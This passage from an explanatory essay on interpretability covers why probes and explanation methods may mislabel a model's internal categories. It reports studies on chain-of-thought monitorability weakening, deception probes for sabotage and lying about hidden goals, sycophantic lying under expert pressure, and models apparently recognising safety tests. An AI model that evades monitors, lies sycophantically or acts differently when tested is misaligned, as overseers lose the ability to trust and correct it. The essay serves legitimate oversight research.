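With correct labels, the researcher sees a score of 95 per cent on the training statements and probably attributes the errors to noise. With readers' labels, the probe that reads acceptance scores higher than the one that reads truth on both sets. The researcher would see the score of 60 per cent, which reveals the problem, only if someone had correct answers to questions that readers find hard.

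Most of the usual checks would also fail to show that the researcher has given the category the wrong name. The category is consistent, it fits new statements, and altering it could well change what the model writes, so by those criteria it is a valid internal ontology.

A mismatch about heads can produce a lower score than a mismatch between acceptance and truth, yet do less damage. The correct SUD tree for the dog and the cat scored 44 per cent before conversion and 100 per cent after, and the conversion used only labels and word classes. A rule that converted acceptance into truth would have to reverse the verdict on the statements that readers misjudge, and finding those statements would require already knowing what is true. Of the four kinds of difference between UD and SUD, the mismatch between acceptance and truth is closest to partial overlap.

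If the model had a separate category for truth, a different probe might find it. The training set contains 50 statements that could distinguish the two categories, but only if the statements are labeled correctly.

### Truth probes on new data

Overseers currently learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that source is becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models tested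 earlier could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better before any further training are also better at reasoning without writing out their steps. It mentions that overseers could also monitor internal states. Probes of those states are therefore more valuable, provided they work on kinds of statement they weren't trained on.

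In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained separate linear probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and did well on the other four.

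The probes then failed on sycophantic lying, scoring about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. One would expect this sort of failure when what is true differs from what is accepted. But the label is disputable, because the model may come to represent an apparent expert's answer as more likely to be true.

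In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Someone who thinks a true statement can't be a lie would reverse the labels, which would turn a score of 0.55 into 0.45. The probes do badly with either set of labels, so the choice of labels can't explain this failure. The probes also can't have been tracking truth alone or expectation alone, since either would have produced a score near 0 or 1.

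A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the internal states contained the information and the narrower probes had missed it. But the researchers had labels for every kind of lie, and an overseer won't have labels for a kind that nobody has thought of. Adding the general direction to the model's internal states also slightly worsened performance, whereas adding narrower directions made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may not use the general direction to produce true answers, even though a probe can read it.

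Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to widen the gap. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before this training and 0.62 after it. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need retesting on the next.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an even sharper failure. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from the fourth layer on. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated versions, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe would do this if it detected that two things go together, such as Paris and France, and ignored the word "not". This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the mismatch is as easy to repair as one about heads, because anyone can see whether a sentence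 contains "not" and reverse the probe's verdict. In the middle layers, the probes handled negation without any repair.

Larger models seem to do better with negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally fail on new tasks, but it tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Model size may explain part of this disagreement, but it can't explain all the failures, because Ying and colleagues' probes failed on a model with 70 billion parameters.

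*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier deception probes that were meant to detect an intention to lie but often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. These probes may have picked up a broader contrast between factual and creative writing. A model may well have a sound category for text that isn't meant literally, and an overseer who treated that category as deception would raise many false alarms.

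*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more favourable results. It cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, so it trains more flexible probes on a very diverse set of falsehoods. It reports that these probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model doesn't put into words. The tests included long records of agents' actions and models that lied about a hidden goal, which are much closer to what an overseer would face than lists of facts. Together with the results of Ying and colleagues' joint training, these findings suggest that many of the failures come from narrow training data. A probe trained on broader data could still recognise many familiar kinds of deception but miss a new one.

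### Whether models come to share human categories

*core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge rests on the assumption that the diamond is a natural abstraction for both the predictor and people, however alien the predictor is. A natural abstraction is a category that different learners tend to arrive at because it is useful for predicting the world. Without some overlap of this kind, there might be no natural difference between a translator and a simulator, in which case the problem would have no solution.

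We have reason to expect some overlap between a model's categories and ours. A diamond stays in one piece and moves as a unit, so a learner that tracks it can predict a great deal from little information. *Natural Latents* sets out conditions that guarantee translation in at least one direction. The Othello experiments also support some overlap, since seven kinds of model learned the layout of the board. Larger models' better handling of negation is weaker support, because a truth category might become clearer with ability even if other categories did not.

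Othello also supports a more cautious view, that learners can share the facts about a domain and still divide it differently. Othello-GPT represented the same board that people see but sorted the discs differently. Linguists are all human and study much the same sentences, yet they still disagree about which word in a phrase is its head.

Christiano and colleagues also doubt that human understanding will keep up with what networks learn. They imagine a future network that predicts how proteins fold, and suggest that training it to explain the folding as well might require many more resources. Natural abstractions would reduce this problem only if the network relied on the categories a biologist would want explained. It might have those categories but use others for most of its predictions.

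Even if language models converged strongly on the same categories, that would not show what those categories are. The models learn from much the same text, and people wrote most of it. What people accept influences that text throughout, so "readers would accept this" could be as natural a category for a model as "this is true". If ten models all converged on "readers would accept this", a truth probe might transfer well between them and make the same mistakes on each.

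The case for natural abstractions is also stronger for diamonds than for deception. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and on conventions about bluffing, politeness and fiction that vary between groups. A model that learned from all those groups could reasonably have several categories for what an overseer calls deception.

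## Ways to work with a model whose categories are not ours

When a tester suspects that a model's categories differ from the labels, changing the test is the easiest option. Teaching people the model's categories or training the model to use human ones takes more work, but researchers have tried both. They have also trained language models to describe internal states in plain English, so that nobody has to choose the categories beforehand.

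### Testing under more than one scheme

A tester can score a model against every labeling scheme that competent people use and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. For a syntactic probe, this means converting the UD treebank to SUD, training a second probe, and reporting separate scores for the links that the schemes share and the links on which they differ.

The table gives those scores, ignoring direction, for two of the earlier trees of "The dog has chased the cat from the room": the correct SUD tree and the UD-format tree that wrongly attaches "room" to "cat".

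| Tree | All UD links | Shared links | Links only in UD | Links only in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reading, SUD format | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong reading, UD format | 7 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The usual UD score is higher for the wrong reading. The shared links don't distinguish the trees either, because UD and SUD draw the link that shows where "from the room" belongs differently. Only the last two columns show that one tree is complete under SUD and the other matches neither scheme.

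*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) compares how 13 vision-language models, which represent pictures and text as vectors in a shared space, group everyday things with three published human hierarchies of concepts, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. Under all three, the setups that classified pictures more accurately tended to group things less like people do, but the strength of this trade-off depended on the hierarchy. The correlations were about −0.45 for SUMO, −0.21 for OpenCyc and −0.29 for Yago. A study that used only SUMO would therefore have found that accuracy accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in how human-like the groups are, compared with 4 per cent for one that used only OpenCyc.

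Agreement between schemes is weaker evidence when the schemes share a source. Schwalbe and colleagues matched the models' groups to all three hierarchies through WordNet, a database of English words, so an error in WordNet could affect all three results.

People who follow the same scheme also disagree, which researchers call human label variation. Treebanks usually keep one label per case and discard the rest as noise. Suppose ten annotators judge whether "from the room" is an argument of "chased", and six say it is. One probe gives "argument" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99. A common penalty for a probe is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. If the majority label counts as correct, the overconfident probe gets the lower penalty, 0.01 against 0.51. Averaging the penalty over all ten annotators' labels instead favors the probe that matches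 their uncertainty, with 0.67 against 1.85.

This takes ten annotators instead of one, and some of their disagreement will come from carelessness. Asking the same people to label the sentences again later would help, because a slip is less likely to recur than a considered judgement. But extra annotators don't help when they all make the same mistake, as when everybody believes a false statement.

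### Measuring how far the categories differ

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) measure the mismatch between a model's categories and human ones by looking at which labels the model confuses. They assume that a model tends to confuse things it treats as similar. If it splits nearly all its probability for a picture between "oak" and "maple", its categories fit the human hierarchy at the level of "tree".

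The method adds up the probabilities of the classes in each human group and compares the uncertainty, measured as entropy (H = −Σ p log p), before and after. The table shows three cases in which a model divides its probability 60/20/20 between three classes. The shark gets the 60 per cent in the second case.

| Classes the model considers | Human groups | Entropy of classes | Entropy of groups | Uncertainty removed |
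|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | Trees | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish; aquatic mammals | 0.95 | 0.67 | 29% |
| Three unrelated things | Three groups | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |

Boggust and colleagues applied this to an image classifier that was right 67.7 per cent of the time. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74 per cent of its uncertainty disappeared when those five labels were grouped as "people". But most of its mistakes were not of this harmless kind. In about half of them, the model spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

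A poor match can also result from a flaw in the human scheme. The hierarchy has two groups of vehicles only because the dataset's makers gave every group exactly five members, and the classifier seemed not to have learned one of the two. In another case, four medical coding experts used the method to compare hospital records with ICD-9, the World Health Organization's older classification of diseases. They found that hospital staff used the catch-all "unspecified" codes too often, which the next edition tried to reduce by adding more specific codes. A model that learned from those records would match their labels well but the official scheme less well.

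The choice of labels can greatly change a test's result. One test of language models compares a specific answer, such as "Alberta", with a general one, such as "Canada". The larger BERT model gave the specific location a higher probability in 42 per cent of cases. When Boggust and colleagues compared the full set of more specific answers in WordNet with the full set of more general ones, the figure rose to 97 per cent. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares the highest probability in each set and so favours the set with more words.

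Abstraction alignment needs an existing hierarchy, and it can't detect a mismatch when the model is confident and right. Schwalbe and colleagues avoid the second problem by building a tree from the model's vectors. They average the vectors for each class, repeatedly merge the closest classes, and name each new group after the nearest WordNet entry. To check whether the tree describes the model, they use it to classify pictures, starting from the top. With 10 classes this was about 94 per cent as accurate as the model's ordinary classification, but with 1,000 classes it was only 26 per cent as accurate. The 1,000-class tree is therefore poor evidence of how the model's categories differ from ours. The image and text halves of the same model also produced different trees, so a model may not have a single hierarchy to compare.

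### Learning the model's categories

People who have measured a mismatch still need a way to talk about it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind them that they still have to find out what it represents.

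One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses it. To create a word for a model's own idea of a good answer, researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The gap is small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4.

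In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven behaviours, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, with 2,100 training examples for each. They also asked the model what each new word meant, and checked the description it gave by using that in the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far each wording closed the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

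| Wording in the prompt | Average over seven behaviours | Overusing the word "like" |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 92% | 103% |
| Model's long description of it | 83% | 32% |
| Model's best one-word synonym | 39% | 5% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but the one for the word that made the model overuse "like" missed most of that word's effect. Some synonyms also affected models in ways no English speaker would expect. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

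People had chosen all seven behaviours in advance, so these results mainly show that people can teach a model a word. Chess offers better evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in its internal states and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

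They began with positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the internal state for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ the state for one in the rejected line. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, and this stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped another 27.1 per cent because the concepts were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

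The grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. This is encouraging, but no comparison group studied other puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

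*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the study, describes a failure with a concept that involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later one, because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that people and AlphaZero prioritize the same considerations differently. If so, people may also have to unlearn a habit when they learn a concept.

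### Training the model to use human categories

A concept bottleneck model has to reach its answer through categories that people have named. In a model that identifies birds, one part of the network estimates features such as "red wings" and "curved beak", and a second part names the species from those estimates alone. A person can inspect the estimates, correct one, and see whether the answer changes.

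The restriction can reduce accuracy, because the second part can't use anything that the named features leave out. Refitting an existing model to a human hierarchy can also reduce accuracy. Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small network to rearrange a model's vectors so that two of ten classes, such as cars and frogs, swapped places in its hierarchy. Classification accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in the four models they tested. A more sensible hierarchy might reduce accuracy less than one that puts frogs among the vehicles, but they report the same kind of trade-off when the target was the closest tree that a human ontology allows.

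The named categories can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the first part of the network gives "red wings" a value of 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. A yes-or-no feature reported to two decimal places has about a hundred possible values, which is enough to also encode a category that nobody named.

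One way to check for leakage is to round every estimate to 0 or 1 and measure accuracy again. A large drop suggests leakage, although rounding also removes real uncertainty about whether the wings are red. In a system with a feature called "honest", the extra decimals in the estimates could separate lies that reviewers catch from lies they miss. If the labels come from the reviewers' judgements, training may produce a feature for what people would call honest, which is the human simulator problem again.

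### Descriptions in ordinary language

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, such as whether that model represents a user as lying. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. Researchers can only train and grade oracles on questions whose answers they already have, so the training data brings back the human labels. The answers are also hard to rely on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In some of its own tests, the oracles' stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

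Natural language autoencoders don't need the answers in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an internal state h into a text, and the other tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt state. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the internal states.

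Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that translating the explanations into French or shuffling their points barely affected reconstruction, so the two copies were probably not using a hidden code. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, turned the edited text back into an internal state, and used that state to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time. They also searched explanations for signs that the model recognised safety and ability tests as tests. Such signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. Nobody can confirm what the model believed, but the signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

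The explanations also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are statements that recur at several neighbouring words.

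*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the internal state. In syntax, for example, one explanation might call "has" the head of "chased" while another calls "chased" the head of "has". If the second copy has learned to turn either sentence into the same vector, both get a perfect score. The score then can't distinguish UD from SUD, and the explanations may repeat whichever account was more common in the model's training text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates explanations one claim at a time, using 1,517 claims from one released system, but someone still has to decide what would make a claim about heads true.

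*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the method reveals information that a model can't report. Qwen3-8B was asked for the period of an old book, the age of a blogger, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from explanations of its internal states than from the original text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so there is little hidden knowledge for these tests to find in the best models.

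After the early part of training, explanations became less informative about the book's period and the model's mathematical methods, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the explanations became vague. Explaining every word of a long transcript also takes too much computation. Averaging the internal states over a stretch of text reduced the computation and helped to reveal invented facts that ran through a whole passage, but it hid information present at only a few words.

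### Our terms or the model's

Advocates of fitting the model to human terms want answers that people can check. A hospital has to bill by official disease codes, and a law against harm uses the legislature's idea of harm. Learning a new vocabulary for every model would also take time that overseers may not have, especially if the next version of the model uses different categories.

The reason to learn the model's terms is that people who rely on a label don't see what it leaves out. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. They accept that a long English description may exist for any concept, but argue that people need short words they can combine, as "house" combines with "boat". This argument is about convenience, which would matter to an overseer who has to read thousands of transcripts.

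Learning the model's terms was very easy in Othello-GPT, where people only had to replace "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". Learning AlphaZero's chess concepts was much harder, and Schut and colleagues could teach only those that passed their filters. The discarded concepts may include some that matter to AlphaZero's play, so this approach may still leave something hidden. A bottleneck may too, because extra information can leak through it.

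An overseer can estimate how much the human categories miss without identifying what they miss. The overseer uses one model to predict the system's next action from the human categories alone, and another to predict it from the full internal state. If the second model predicts much better, something outside the human categories affects the system's behaviour and is worth identifying. The overseer should still use human terms to decide whether to stop an action, because people decide what counts as harm.

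The best response also depends on which of the four kinds of difference separates the categories.

| Kind of difference | Example | Suitable response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same links, opposite direction | "has" and "chased" | Test under both schemes and convert | Conversion errors |
| One scheme is finer | Kinds of tree | Measure how much confusion disappears at the coarser level | The finer distinction may matter |
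| Partial overlap | "Readers would accept this" and "this is true" | Keep both categories and train on cases where they differ | Someone must label those cases correctly |
| No counterpart | AlphaZero's plans | Teach by example, with descriptions as leads | Experts' time, and concepts nobody can learn |

A concept bottleneck suits the second kind best when the human categories are coarser than the model's and the lost detail doesn't matter. It is a poor choice when the categories only partly overlap, because training would reward the model for encoding its own category in small variations in the scores for ours.
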